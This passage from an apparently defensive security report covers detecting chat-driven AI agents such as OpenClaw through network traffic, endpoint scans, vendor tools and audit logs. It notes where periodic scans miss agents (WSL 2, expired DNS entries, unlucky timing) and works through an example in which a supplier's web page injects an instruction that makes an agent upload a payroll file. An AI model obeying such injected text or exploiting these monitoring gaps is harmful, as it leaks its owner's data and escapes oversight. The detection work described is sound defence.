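A chat-driven agent receives its orders over its chat connection, which the researchers left out. Traffic on that connection may look quite different from the agent's traffic with the model. If the gateway waits for the complete answer before posting it, the chat traffic lacks the token-by-token pattern that most of these methods rely on.

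An agent's traffic varies between messaging services. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw uses separate software for each service, including Telegram's bot interface and, for WhatsApp, a library called Baileys. A classifier trained on an agent's Telegram traffic might therefore fail on the same agent's WhatsApp traffic.

Research on messaging applications shows that their encrypted traffic carries information. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of someone who exchanges large bursts of messages late at night. An observer could guess at that person's sleep and social habits without reading the messages. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the same reasoning could apply to an agent that answers within seconds at four in the morning.

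*An Empirical Comparison of Security and Privacy Characteristics of Android Messaging Apps* (2026) measured the traffic of Messenger, Signal and Telegram on one Android phone. When the apps were in the background, Messenger sent about 1.5 kilobytes, while Signal and Telegram sent nothing. When they were open on the screen, Messenger sent five to ten times as much data as the others. Traffic volume might therefore help an observer tell one app from another, but the comparison covered only the ordinary apps and included no bots or agents.

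Telling bots from people by their traffic would be difficult. A bot may reply faster, at all hours and at greater length than a person, but so does a company's customer-service bot, and a person can paste a long text into a desktop app. On WhatsApp, most of a linked agent's traffic may come from people, because the agent also receives its owner's ordinary conversations. Apparently no one has published a test of whether a network observer can tell a chat-driven agent from a person in these conditions.

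The timing between the two connections is a more promising clue. The request to summarise a report would appear as a little data from Telegram, several exchanges with the model's provider, and then data going back to Telegram. If this sequence repeats many times a day with delays of a few seconds, one program is probably handling both connections.

Ordinary behaviour can produce the same sequence. An employee might read a question on Telegram, ask ChatGPT about it and paste the answer into the chat, though usually more slowly. On a busy laptop, some messages will arrive just before an unrelated AI request. The method would also miss scheduled jobs that start without a message, and it could not work with a local model. If the sensor is outside the office router, traffic from many computers may appear to come from one address.

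No published study appears to have measured how often this timing link would correctly detect an agent or raise a false alarm. Even a correct detection could show only that an agent is taking part in a chat, not who controls it.

### Client fingerprints

A defender can also look at how a program opens a TLS connection. The opening message lists the encryption methods and optional features the program supports, and this list depends on the software. JA3 condenses some of these fields into a short code. Its successor, JA4, sorts part of the list first, so reordering that part doesn't change the code. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) describes both as ways to identify the client without decrypting anything.

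A JA3 code often identifies a shared library rather than the program that uses it. Sohail's test client used httpx, a common Python library for making web requests. Its JA3 code matched nothing in a database of known malicious software and showed only that the traffic did not come from a browser. A weather script, an AI agent and malware built on the same version of the library could all produce the same code.

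Client fingerprints are more useful when a defender knows which clients to expect. If a company's staff use only the official Telegram app, a connection to Telegram from a Python library is worth investigating. The source could be an employee's agent, malware such as HEAVYGRAM, or a script that sends server alerts. The company would have to update its list of expected fingerprints when it updates its software.

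### Regular check-ins

RITA is a tool for finding intruders' programs by their regular check-ins. It groups connection records by source and destination and examines the time gaps between connections. One of its two measures is the median absolute deviation, which shows how far a typical gap is from the median gap.

For example, suppose a program makes contact after gaps of 58, 60, 60, 61 and 62 seconds. The median gap is 60 seconds, and the distances from it are 2, 0, 0, 1 and 2 seconds, with a median of 1. A person browsing the web might produce gaps of 3, 40, 95, 600 and 2,000 seconds, for which the same measure is 92 seconds. The second measure, Bowley skewness, shows whether the gaps lean towards the short or the long side. It uses the three quartiles, the values that divide the sorted gaps into four equal parts:

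Skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

The score is close to 1 when the gaps are regular with little skew, and close to 0 when they are irregular. According to Sohail, the American cybersecurity agency CISA considers scores of 0.8 or more worth acting on in its guidance.

This method works poorly on chat services that push messages to the agent. A single connection to Slack in Socket Mode, WhatsApp or Discord can last all day, so there may be no gaps between connections to measure. OpenClaw polls Telegram with repeated requests, but many of them can share one connection, and an incoming message cuts short the wait for a response.

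An agent's scheduled jobs may be easier to notice. If an agent runs a check every 30 minutes and contacts the model each time, it would produce up to 48 evenly spaced contacts a day. But e-mail programs, backup software and update checkers also run on timers, so regular timing is a reason to find out which program is responsible, not proof of an intruder.

In Sohail's tests, RITA gave simulated traffic between agents and their tools a score of zero. It also gave the simulated intruder programs zero, because their short runs produced too few connections, so we can infer little about real agents from the comparison. To learn how RITA treats a chat-driven agent, a defender would have to record the agent's traffic for days or weeks.

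### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a company records 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector finds 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will find 9.5 malicious sessions and raise about 1,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the false ones will take more than 160 hours.

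Bayes' formula gives the precision for any such case. If p is the share of sessions that are malicious (the base rate), D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

Precision = D × p / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

With the numbers above, the share of flagged sessions that are malicious is 0.95 × 0.0001 / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 0.9%. The false-alarm rate affects this share much more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would catch an average of only half a malicious session more per 100,000 sessions, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove 99% of the work spent on false alarms.

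| False-alarm rate | Malicious sessions found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | About 10 | 49% |
| About 1 in 95,000 | 9.5 | About 1 | 90% |

The last row comes from solving the formula for F. If q is the precision the company wants, then:

F = D × p × (1 − q) / (q × (1 − p))

For q = 0.9, F is about 0.0000106, or one false alarm in roughly 95,000 harmless sessions.

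The example's 1% false-alarm rate is close to what the best published evidence shows. In the test by Li and colleagues, Deep Fingerprinting found 85% of malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of 189 harmless ones, or 1.1%. If it performed the same way on the company's 100,000 sessions, it would on average find 8.5 malicious sessions and raise nearly 1,060 false alerts.

Some of the other methods raised no false alarms in that test, but 189 harmless runs are too few to demonstrate a very low false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 1 in 95,000, researchers would need about 285,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. These sessions would also have to resemble the company's own traffic, including traffic from its approved agents.

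A company can improve precision by running the detector on fewer sessions. Suppose it first selects the computers that contact both Telegram's bot address and a model provider, and this leaves 1,000 sessions, including all 10 malicious ones. With the original 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would raise about 10 false alerts and 9.5 correct ones, so precision would rise from 0.9% to 49%.

This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, which may be too optimistic. The first filter removes ordinary browsing and video calls, which are easy to distinguish from an agent's traffic, and leaves mainly approved agents, employees' own agents and company bots. An agent controlled by a stranger may produce the same traffic as one controlled by its owner, so the detector could be wrong much more often within this smaller group. The company would then need to find out which program opened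 each connection and who sent instructions to that program.

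## Finding the agent on the computer where it runs

A firewall log might show that a laptop contacted Telegram and then a model provider, but not whether the same program made both connections. The laptop's operating system can show this, because it lists each open connection with the process, or running program, that owns it. It also records which user each process runs under and which other process started it, so a defender who can read these records doesn't have to guess from the timing of the connections.

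A program on the laptop fills other gaps too. It can look for agents while the laptop is at home, and it can find an agent that uses a local model and so never contacts a model provider.

Canale and Soulis studied what AI agents leave behind on Windows computers. They sorted the evidence into six layers, wrote an open-source program called Agent Detector that reads all six, and tested it on simulated agents.

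### Six layers of evidence

The table compares what Agent Detector found for two agents on the same computer: Claude Code, which is a packaged product, and a short Python script that imitated an agent. A shell is a program that runs text commands.

| Layer | What it covers | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | The program's name, location and publisher | Recognised by its install location | Only the general-purpose Python program |
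| Runtime structure | The command line, parent and child processes, and loaded components | Two kinds of shell running | One shell running |
| Network | Open connections and the services at the other end | A connection to Anthropic | A connection to Anthropic |
| Installation | Installed programs, editor extensions and packages | An editor extension, a package and a launcher | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings folders, declared tools and the address of the model service | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
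| History | Windows' records of past runs, and the dates on an agent's history folders | Recent activity in its history folder | Nothing |

Four of these layers can reveal an agent that isn't currently running. The runtime and network layers show only current activity, and the script left evidence only in those two. After the script stops, Windows may still have a record that Python ran, but Python also runs many programs that aren't agents.

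OpenClaw is closer to Claude Code in this respect, because it has an installation and a data folder, but a detector still needs rules that match them. Agent Detector's catalogue covers 39 tools. OpenClaw is not among them, having appeared after Canale and Soulis designed the detector. Until someone adds it, Agent Detector can find OpenClaw only through the general rules it uses for home-made scripts.

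By early February, defenders had a more specific tool, a script from the company Knostic that looks for file names associated with OpenClaw, such as its data folder, and for a container running it. Ullrich (2026) recommended the script in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, a diary entry for the security-training organisation SANS, but added that organisations with decent endpoint monitoring may not need it. A match doesn't prove that OpenClaw is in use, because folders can remain after software is uninstalled. Canale and Soulis found leftovers from three uninstalled AI tools on their own test computer.

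A reader asked Ullrich whether defenders could detect OpenClaw on the network instead. He replied that it wouldn't be easy, because OpenClaw has no central server and connects to whatever services and models its owner has configured. He doubted that network detection would work well without decrypting TLS.

### Behavioural twins

A home-made script has no product name to search for, so a defender might look for its behaviour instead. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but plenty of ordinary software does too. For example, npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, downloads them over an encrypted connection and runs their setup scripts in a shell.

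Canale and Soulis turn this problem into a short formal argument. They describe the traces of a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

β(p) is the program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. ι(p) is its identity, meaning any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher, a package or a server. Names of general-purpose programs, such as the Windows command shell, count as behaviour because they show what a program does and not which product it is.

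Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only β must then give both the same result:

f(a) = f(b)

A detector that cannot distinguish an agent from another program will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the other program. Suppose a script contacts a model service every five seconds and passes a command to a shell each time. Changing only the address, to that of a public index of Python packages, turns the script into ordinary automation with the same behaviour.

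Canale and Soulis call the statement trivial, and its practical importance depends on how many real programs come close to being twins. They also note that real agents may differ from real automation in ways that a better behavioural detector could use, such as the token-by-token pattern of a model's answer or the delay between the end of an answer and the next command. Timing counts as behaviour under their definition, so the argument doesn't rule out such a detector. They tested only two simple rules, which used the process tree and the presence of a connection.

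### How Agent Detector identifies an agent

Agent Detector reports a probable agent when a process contacts a known model service and has a shell or similar program among its child or grandchild processes. This rules out package installers, which don't contact a model, and simple chat programs that only display a model's answers.

The program normally runs once an hour. It lists the processes and their connections, compares the remote addresses with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services, and then checks what each matching process has started. It leaves web browsers to the company's proxy. It doesn't read prompts or the contents of files, and it sends nothing over the network while scanning. A typical scan took 154 milliseconds, or less than ten seconds of processor time a day.

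Windows lists a connection's numerical address but not the name of the service. Agent Detector has two ways to find the name, one of which is to check the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names that programs have looked up and the addresses they received. If a catalogued name recently led to that address, the connection probably belongs to that service. The match is weaker when a content delivery network uses the same address for unrelated websites.

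Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its own service, so Agent Detector can recognise a connection to Anthropic even when the DNS cache is empty. A connection to that range is enough for a medium-confidence finding, whereas one identified through the DNS cache gets only low confidence unless the process has also started a shell.

The shell requirement can miss some agents that run their tools inside their own process, since reading a file or fetching a web page doesn't necessarily require a shell. If OpenClaw reads a report without a shell and sends the text to a model for a summary, the probable-agent rule would not apply. Agent Detector could still report that a program is using a model service, but that is also true of software that never acts on the computer.

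### What the tests found

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. They ran the full set five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights, all on one workstation. In each test they started the program, waited eight seconds, and observed it for 24 seconds while Agent Detector scanned three times.

Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real AI service with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. The service rejected each request, so no model chose any actions in these tests. The AI components were a program that loaded model-running software, a tool server with no agent attached, and a program that contacted a model but had no tools. The harmless workloads were three behavioural twins, five programming tasks such as installing packages, and a loop of commands that had inherited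 a setting for an AI service.

The table shows the results with ordinary user rights. A program counts as found if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs. Flagging an AI component does not count as an error, since companies may want to know about such components too.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components flagged, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
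| Script-running program with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any program with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. On the workstation, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop program, which both keep connections open and start shells. Agent Detector distinguished the agents from their twins by checking which service each one contacted.

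Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Canale and Soulis had already used the same test cases to find and fix its mistakes. One earlier version had wrongly flagged the loop of commands, and another had missed every agent whose provider used a shared delivery network. The score therefore doesn't show how well the program handles new cases. Two of the 12 agents also went undetected in two of their five runs. With administrator rights, the program found 11 of the 12.

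Nine harmless workloads are also far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if they were a random sample of office software, a detector that wrongly flagged 28% of such programs would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the nine. When unauthorised agents are rare, most alerts could be false even at a much lower false-alarm rate. Canale and Soulis say their tests can't rank detectors but do show where each kind of evidence fails.

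### Agents that a periodic scan misses

The tests also favoured Agent Detector because each scan came within seconds of the agent starting. To see what happens later, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted Anthropic every ten seconds, closed the connection after five, and started a brief shell for each call. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals. Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 scans (38%) and detected both the connection and a shell in only four. It would therefore have missed most of the agent's activity if the provider had no reserved addresses.

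The same agent had given a misleading result in the main tests, where Agent Detector found it in three of five runs with ordinary rights and in none with administrator rights. The difference came from timing, not the extra rights. The scans and the agent's calls both followed regular schedules, so small differences in timing decided whether they coincided. For the same reason, an hourly scan might always or never catch an OpenClaw agent that checks for work every 30 minutes. Scanning at random times would avoid this problem.

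Agent Detector can also fail to identify the service an agent is using once the service's name expires from the DNS cache. Canale and Soulis ran agents that kept a connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, which all use shared delivery networks. They scanned each agent every 15 seconds for six minutes and repeated the experiment three times. Every agent stayed connected throughout, but Agent Detector could not identify any of the services after 295 seconds because their names had expired. It identified the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds in one repetition, for ten seconds in another, and not at all in the third.

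When the agents closed their connections after each call, they had to look up the service's name again, which refreshed the cache. Agent Detector then identified the service in 25 of the 31 scans that found an agent connected. An agent that reconnects often is therefore easier to identify while connected, but a scan is less likely to find it connected.

A chat-driven agent may contact its model only briefly. If a computer is on all day and its owner sends ten requests, each of which keeps a model connection open for 20 seconds, the connections are open for a total of 200 seconds a day. A detector that scanned 24 times a day, at times unrelated to the requests, would catch one of them about once every 18 days. The gateway might be running all day, so a detector that recognised it would have a much better chance of finding the agent.

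All the detectors missed an agent inside WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. The agent's processes and connections belonged to the virtual machine, so they did not appear in the Windows lists that the detectors read. A network sensor could still record traffic leaving the laptop.

### Continuous logging

A company can record events as they happen instead of checking once an hour. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, can record each new process, as well as network connections and DNS lookups along with the program that made them. Commercial endpoint-security products collect similar records.

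With these records, a defender could search for a process that looked up a model service and then started a shell. This is close to Agent Detector's rule, but it would also work for an agent that ran for only five seconds. An hourly scan has a 1 in 720 chance of happening during such a short run. The log would also still contain the lookup after the DNS entry had expired and Windows had removed it from its cache.

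Canale and Soulis suggest this method but did not test it, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. It needs a system that can collect and search a large volume of events from every computer. It also doesn't find an agent that someone has installed but not yet used, whereas a scan can find the agent's files. A company could use occasional scans to find installed agents and continuous logging to learn when they run.

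The log is also more useful than a scan after an incident. Suppose an agent sent out a file on Tuesday and the company found out on Friday. Tuesday's log could show which process made the connection, which user it ran under, and what else it started. A scan on Friday might find only that the agent was installed.

### Who commands the agent

Agent Detector's catalogue lists model providers, services that resell or host models, AI coding tools and AI websites. It has no entries for Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack or Discord as chat services. It can therefore find a chat-driven agent, but it can't show that the instructions come from a chat or identify who sends them.

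Adding chat services to the catalogue would be a sensible next step. A process connected to both Telegram and a model provider is stronger evidence of a chat-driven agent than two nearby bursts of traffic in a firewall log. The chat connection may also stay open for hours, so a scan is more likely to catch it than the model connection. However, the chat service's name could expire from the DNS cache, just as OpenAI's did. An agent on Signal would need an extra rule, because a separate program normally holds the connection to Signal's servers. Canale and Soulis did not test a rule of this kind.

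Even with such a rule, a detector could not tell an agent that obeys its owner from one that obeys an intruder. Both run the same software and contact the same services, so they can match in identity as well as behaviour. If the owner asks for a summary of a report, the endpoint records might show the gateway, its connections to Telegram and the model, and access to the file. The records could be identical if a stranger using the owner's account asked for the same summary.

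Tracing a process back to the program that started it can identify an agent, but it doesn't show who instructed the agent. Canale and Soulis ran their tests with an AI coding agent, and Agent Detector at first attributed one of the test programs to that agent. The attribution was correct, because the agent had started the program, but the process tree could not show who had asked it to.

An intruder's later actions may be easier to distinguish from the owner's. In Zenity's demonstration, endpoint logs could have recorded traces of the added Telegram connection, the scheduled task and the remote-control program Sliver. A defender would need to ask the owner about the first two, since the owner might have had a good reason to add them. Sliver would be much harder to explain unless the company had arranged a security test. An intruder who only asks the agent to read files and reply in the chat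 may leave none of these signs.

### DTEX's indicators for chat instructions

DTEX has published an indicator for instructions that arrive through a messaging application. The indicator is a process that runs an OpenClaw command with a message attached while connecting to other services on the same computer. In its tests, DTEX saw connections to ports used by Ollama, a program that runs models locally, and by a web proxy. The process's command line contains the whole message, so an investigator can read the instruction without decrypting network traffic.

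This is the most direct endpoint evidence of a chat instruction described so far, but it probably has two limits. First, a command line can contain the message without identifying the sender, and someone at the keyboard could run the same kind of command. Second, the indicator depends on OpenClaw starting a separate command for the message, which might not happen if the gateway handles the message inside its main process. DTEX found that OpenClaw, when installed directly on the computer, may run as a single long-lived process that rarely starts a shell.

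DTEX found that agents in containers were sometimes easier to detect. Its sensor can't observe what happens inside a container, but NanoClaw and NemoClaw also run supporting programs outside it. These include programs that manage the containers and, for NemoClaw, one that passes messages to and from Telegram. The sensor can record these programs and the commands they start.

This is consistent with the WSL 2 result, because Canale and Soulis put the whole agent inside the virtual machine, while the agents DTEX describes had parts running outside their containers. A defender therefore needs to know whether the agent uses a container and where the gateway and its supporting programs run.

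DTEX also looks for installation commands, such as the one that downloads NanoClaw's code during setup. These are rare enough for an analyst to check each one and ask whether the employee had permission. Other signs include bursts of new processes, repeated network connections, and activity on a computer that nobody appears to be using. Activity on an unattended computer fits a chat-driven agent well, since its owner may be elsewhere giving it instructions by phone, but an overnight backup can also cause it.

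DTEX sells this kind of detection but gives no error rates for its indicators, and there is no other published evidence of how often they work. It acknowledges that some will produce false alarms, especially a broad search for AI-related keywords, which it recommends only as a starting point. It expects another indicator, based on the shell snapshots that agents take, to work better among staff who don't write software. The indicators are still useful ideas for a company to test, and DTEX itself advises testing and adjusting its rules before using them widely.

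Command lines can also contain passwords and API keys, so a monitoring system that saves full command lines to capture an agent's instructions could also store its credentials. DTEX warns that these secrets may end up in logs that a company can't easily erase. Agent Detector removes the secrets it recognises before saving a command line.

### Microsoft's discovery of local agents

In May, Microsoft (2026) announced previews of tools for finding AI agents on computers and in the cloud. Microsoft Defender, its security software, covers individual computers. Microsoft says Defender can find OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, among other agents, on Windows. Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once, so if one person runs Claude Code in 15 folders on the same laptop, its inventory shows one agent.

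Microsoft says that Defender can show the related process, user and device for each agent, and when it first found the agent. It can also show whether the agent approves actions automatically. An intruder may have turned on automatic approval, but the owner may also have chosen it for convenience, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of a break-in.

Defender can also map which files and services an agent's user has permission to reach. This helps a security team decide which of several hundred agents to check first. An agent on the payroll manager's computer could do more damage than the same agent on a computer with no access to company data.

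The discovery feature doesn't raise alerts, so someone has to browse or search the inventory. Its list covers only named products. Hermes isn't on it, and a home-made script has no product name to match. The inventory also doesn't show which chat account sends the agent its instructions.

A company can also block OpenClaw itself. Microsoft describes an administrator page that could detect and block it during a public preview, but only on Windows computers managed through Intune, its device-management service. Unlike blocking Telegram, this would stop employees from using OpenClaw no matter which chat service they use.

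Defender has a separate feature that checks an agent's activity for prompt injection. According to Microsoft, it can inspect a user's prompt, a tool request before the agent carries it out, and the tool's result. It can block the action or only record it. During the preview, the feature supported Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, but not OpenClaw.

This could help against a hidden instruction in a web page, but less against someone who controls the owner's chat account, because their request would arrive as an ordinary user prompt. Microsoft gives no figures for how many injections the feature catches or how often it blocks harmless work.

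### Telling users or monitoring silently

Companies that find an agent also have to decide whether to tell the employee. Agent Detector shows the user a notice but doesn't block anything. The notice lists the agents found and which of them the company has approved. The user has to accept the notice, which returns after every scan as long as the agent remains.

Canale and Soulis favour this approach because they expect most people with unapproved agents to be trying to work faster, often without knowing the company's rules. A notice can direct them to an approved alternative. Silent discovery gives the security team a list but doesn't help employees follow the policy. Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's deployment guidance, which says "end users are not notified or affected" by its discovery scans.

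Notices also have drawbacks. A false alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong, and people may begin to accept an hourly reminder without reading it. Canale and Soulis suggest starting with a silent trial to find false alarms and complete the list of approved tools. They acknowledge that showing the notice less often might work better, but they have not tested this with users.

A notice can also be unhelpful when a company suspects deliberate theft, because it may lead the suspect to stop or delete evidence. DTEX's monitoring of prompts suits that case better, but it is far more intrusive than recording which agents are installed. A company could limit this monitoring to computers where it has a specific reason for concern.

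A company may have to inform its staff before it scans their computers, even if the scans are silent. Canale and Soulis explain that European data-protection law requires employers to tell employees what data they collect. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council, which represents staff, before introducing this kind of monitoring. Hourly records can show when a person uses an agent during the working day, even if they contain no messages, so companies need to decide how long to keep the records and who can search them.

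For a chat-driven agent, the notice may also appear on a screen that nobody is watching, because the owner is sending requests from a phone elsewhere. If the notice is later accepted, the log shows only that a program running under the user's account recorded the acceptance. The agent may run under that same account, so the record doesn't prove that the owner read the notice.

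## What the chat platform and the agent can record

Endpoint records can't show whether an authorised person requested an agent's action. To find out, an investigator needs the message, the account that sent it, and a record linking the message to the action. The chat platform has part of this evidence and the agent has the rest.

### What platforms record, and how to cut an agent off

The platform can read a bot account's messages, but how much of this record an owner or employer can obtain depends on the service.

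| Service | What an owner or administrator can check | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | On enterprise plans, an audit log of sign-ins, app installations and similar events; messages need a separate export | Remove the app or revoke its token |
| Microsoft Teams | An audit log for the whole organisation, including new apps and bots; a separate tool searches message text | Block or remove the app |
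| Discord | A log of new bots and permission changes on each server, going back 45 days | Remove the bot or reset its token |
| Telegram | The conversation itself; no audit log for the employer | Replace the token through BotFather |
| WhatsApp | The conversation, and a list of linked devices on the owner's phone | Log the device out |

These audit logs mostly record administrative actions rather than messages. Slack's log could show who installed an agent's app, but the company would have to search the messages to find out who asked the agent for a file. On Telegram, an employer can't see an employee's private chat with a bot, so the employer has to rely on the employee's phone or the gateway's records.

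The platform's copy is valuable because an intruder who controls the agent's computer can rewrite the agent's transcript, but not Slack's record of which account posted a message. That record doesn't show who was using the account. Sign-in records sometimes help with this, for example if the manager's account signed in from an unfamiliar address shortly before an unusual request.

Automation labels and rate limits help less. Slack, Discord and Telegram mark a bot's messages as automated, which shows that software wrote them but not who instructed the software. Rate limits stop a bot from flooding a chat, but a single message is enough to instruct an agent to send a file.

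Replacing a bot's token locks out anyone who copied it, but only the bot's owner can do this. In Zenity's demonstration, the Telegram bot belonged to the researchers, so the victim could not have replaced its token, but could have removed the bot from the agent's configuration or reported it to Telegram.

Because of end-to-end encryption, WhatsApp and Signal can't tell a request for a payroll file from a request for a shopping list. The Next Web reported in 2019 that WhatsApp used AI and unencrypted information, such as profile photos and user reports, to look for abuse. This can work well against spam, and WhatsApp was then banning more than two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour, according to NDTV. But an agent that talks only to its owner sends no spam, and the owner has no reason to report it.

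### WhatsApp's rules on AI assistants

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business Platform. Since 15 January 2026, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has let AI companies offer general-purpose assistants on the platform only where the law requires it to, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). As of 15 October, Meta lists these markets as Brazil, Türkiye and the 30 countries of the European Economic Area. It charges the AI companies for each message in Brazil but not in the other markets.

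The exceptions in Europe follow a competition dispute. Meta announced the ban in October 2025, then readmitted rival assistants in March 2026 for a fee. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent, in practice, to the earlier ban (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). In June it ordered Meta to restore free access while the Commission investigates. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until June 2029 at the latest and that Meta said it would appeal. Meta had argued that technical pressures justified keeping the assistants out, but the Commission rejected this, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

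Meta files messages from these assistants under a billing category called "general_purpose_ai". Meta and the AI company can use the category to count these messages, but not to tell who instructs an assistant or what the assistant can do on a computer.

Most of this doesn't affect a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, which connects to WhatsApp as a linked device on a personal account. But Ubergizmo (2025) reports that WhatsApp's Help Center lists automated or bulk messaging and the use of modified versions of the app among the reasons for banning an account. If WhatsApp treats the agent as a breach, the owner could still lose a personal number along with the agent.

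WhatsApp can also restrict an account temporarily. According to GREEN-API, which sells software for connecting to WhatsApp, people with restricted accounts can still write to existing contacts from the phone but can't send from linked devices. The agent then couldn't reply, though it might still receive an instruction and act on it. Bans and restrictions don't depend on whether the agent's orders came from its owner or an intruder.

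### What the agent should record

The gateway is the one program that handles both the message and the action, so it is the natural place to link them. A useful record would contain these fields:

| Field | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Message identifier | Whether the platform has the same message |
| Sender, and how the gateway verified it | Whether that account had permission at the time |
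| Model call | Which model received the request, and when |
| Tool call | What the agent did, and to which file or program |
| Destination | Where any data went |
| Reply | What the agent told the person who asked |
| Trace identifier | Which of these entries belong to the same job |

The software attaches the same code, called a trace identifier, to every step of a job. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for such records, calls each step a span. A span has a start time, an end time and usually a parent, which is the step that led to it. For the request to summarise a report, the first span would cover the handling of the message, with spans for three model calls and two tool calls beneath it.

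Several agents can already produce such records. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes an agent whose model calls, tool calls and hand-offs to other agents appear in a single tree. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives OpenHands, Goose and OpenClaw as further examples but cautions that they differ in maturity.

The shared vocabulary for recording agent activity is unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry advises existing tools not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two agents in one company may record the same kind of activity under different names. A search written for one agent's names could miss the other agent's records without producing an error.

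By default, OpenClaw keeps an audit ledger on the agent's computer that lists each run and each tool action. It records message events only if the owner enables them. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the ledger never stores messages, file names, web addresses, or tool inputs or outputs. With the default settings, an investigator could therefore learn that a tool ran successfully at 10:15, but not which file it read or which message led to it.

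Enabling message events closes only part of this gap. According to OpenClaw, the ledger replaces each message's identifier with a code made with a secret key on that installation. This protects the people in the conversation, but the code won't match the identifier in Slack's records. The setting also applies only to later events, so enabling it after an incident won't record that incident's message events.

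The second feature, which is off by default, sends more detailed records to another system. According to OpenClaw's *OpenTelemetry export*, the gateway can also pass the trace identifier to the model's provider, so investigators can match the provider's records to the same job. Chat messages don't normally arrive with a trace identifier, so the gateway has to create one and store it next to the platform's message identifier. Without that entry, investigators have to match messages to actions by time.

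### An upload that nobody asked for

Suppose a manager instructs an agent through Slack, and the company keeps three logs of the morning's activity. The agent's log is more detailed than OpenClaw's ledger and includes file names. The tables leave out model calls.

Slack's messages from permitted accounts:

| Time | Message | Account | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | M1 | Manager | Summary of a new supplier's web page |
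| 11:30:05 | M2 | Manager | Today's meetings |

The agent's log:

| Time | Trace | Started by | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:14 | T1 | M1 | Fetched the supplier's page |
| 09:02:31 | T1 | M1 | Replied with a summary |
| 10:15:02 | T2 | Timer | Read payroll.xlsx |
| 10:15:06 | T2 | Timer | Uploaded a file |
| 11:30:08 | T3 | M2 | Read the calendar |
| 11:30:12 | T3 | M2 | Replied with a list |

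The company's firewall log:

| Time | Destination | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:14 | Supplier's website | 2 KB |
| 10:15:06 | File-sharing site | 840 KB |
| 11:30:08 | Calendar service | 3 KB |

Each log alone looks fairly ordinary. Slack shows two harmless requests. The agent's log records an upload but not its destination. The destination is in the firewall log, which doesn't identify the file sent. Together, the logs show that the agent read the payroll file and, four seconds later, sent data of a plausible size for that file to a file-sharing site. No message started that job, and the most recent message, sent 73 minutes earlier, was about something else.

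This evidence is enough to justify an investigation but not to establish a break-in. The manager might have told the agent three weeks ago to send the payroll file to the company's accountant every Tuesday at 10:15. That legitimate task would leave the same entries in all three logs.

To tell the two apart, the investigator has to find out when the timer was created and what prompted it. If the agent created it three weeks ago in response to the manager's request for a weekly upload, the job is probably legitimate. If the agent created it at 09:02:25 today while summarising the supplier's page, and the manager had asked only for a summary, the page may have contained a prompt injection.

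The creation record therefore has to last as long as the timer. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol ledger RPCs* gives the ledger's limits as 30 days and 100,000 records, so a weekly task created in spring would have no creation record there by autumn. A gateway that generates more than about 3,300 records a day would lose them before the 30 days were up. OpenClaw notes that the ledger doesn't replace the separate history of scheduled runs, which an investigator would also need.

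A rule that flags any job that no message started would also miss some attacks. If the supplier's page had made the agent upload the payroll file immediately, the upload would belong to trace T1, which started with a genuine message from the manager. The only clue would be that the manager had asked for a summary, not an upload, and a person or program would have to compare the request with the action to find it.

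If an intruder had used the manager's Slack account to request the upload, even that comparison would not reveal the intrusion. The company would have to ask the manager whether they made the request, preferably outside Slack, since the intruder could reply from the same account.

### Whose name appears on an action

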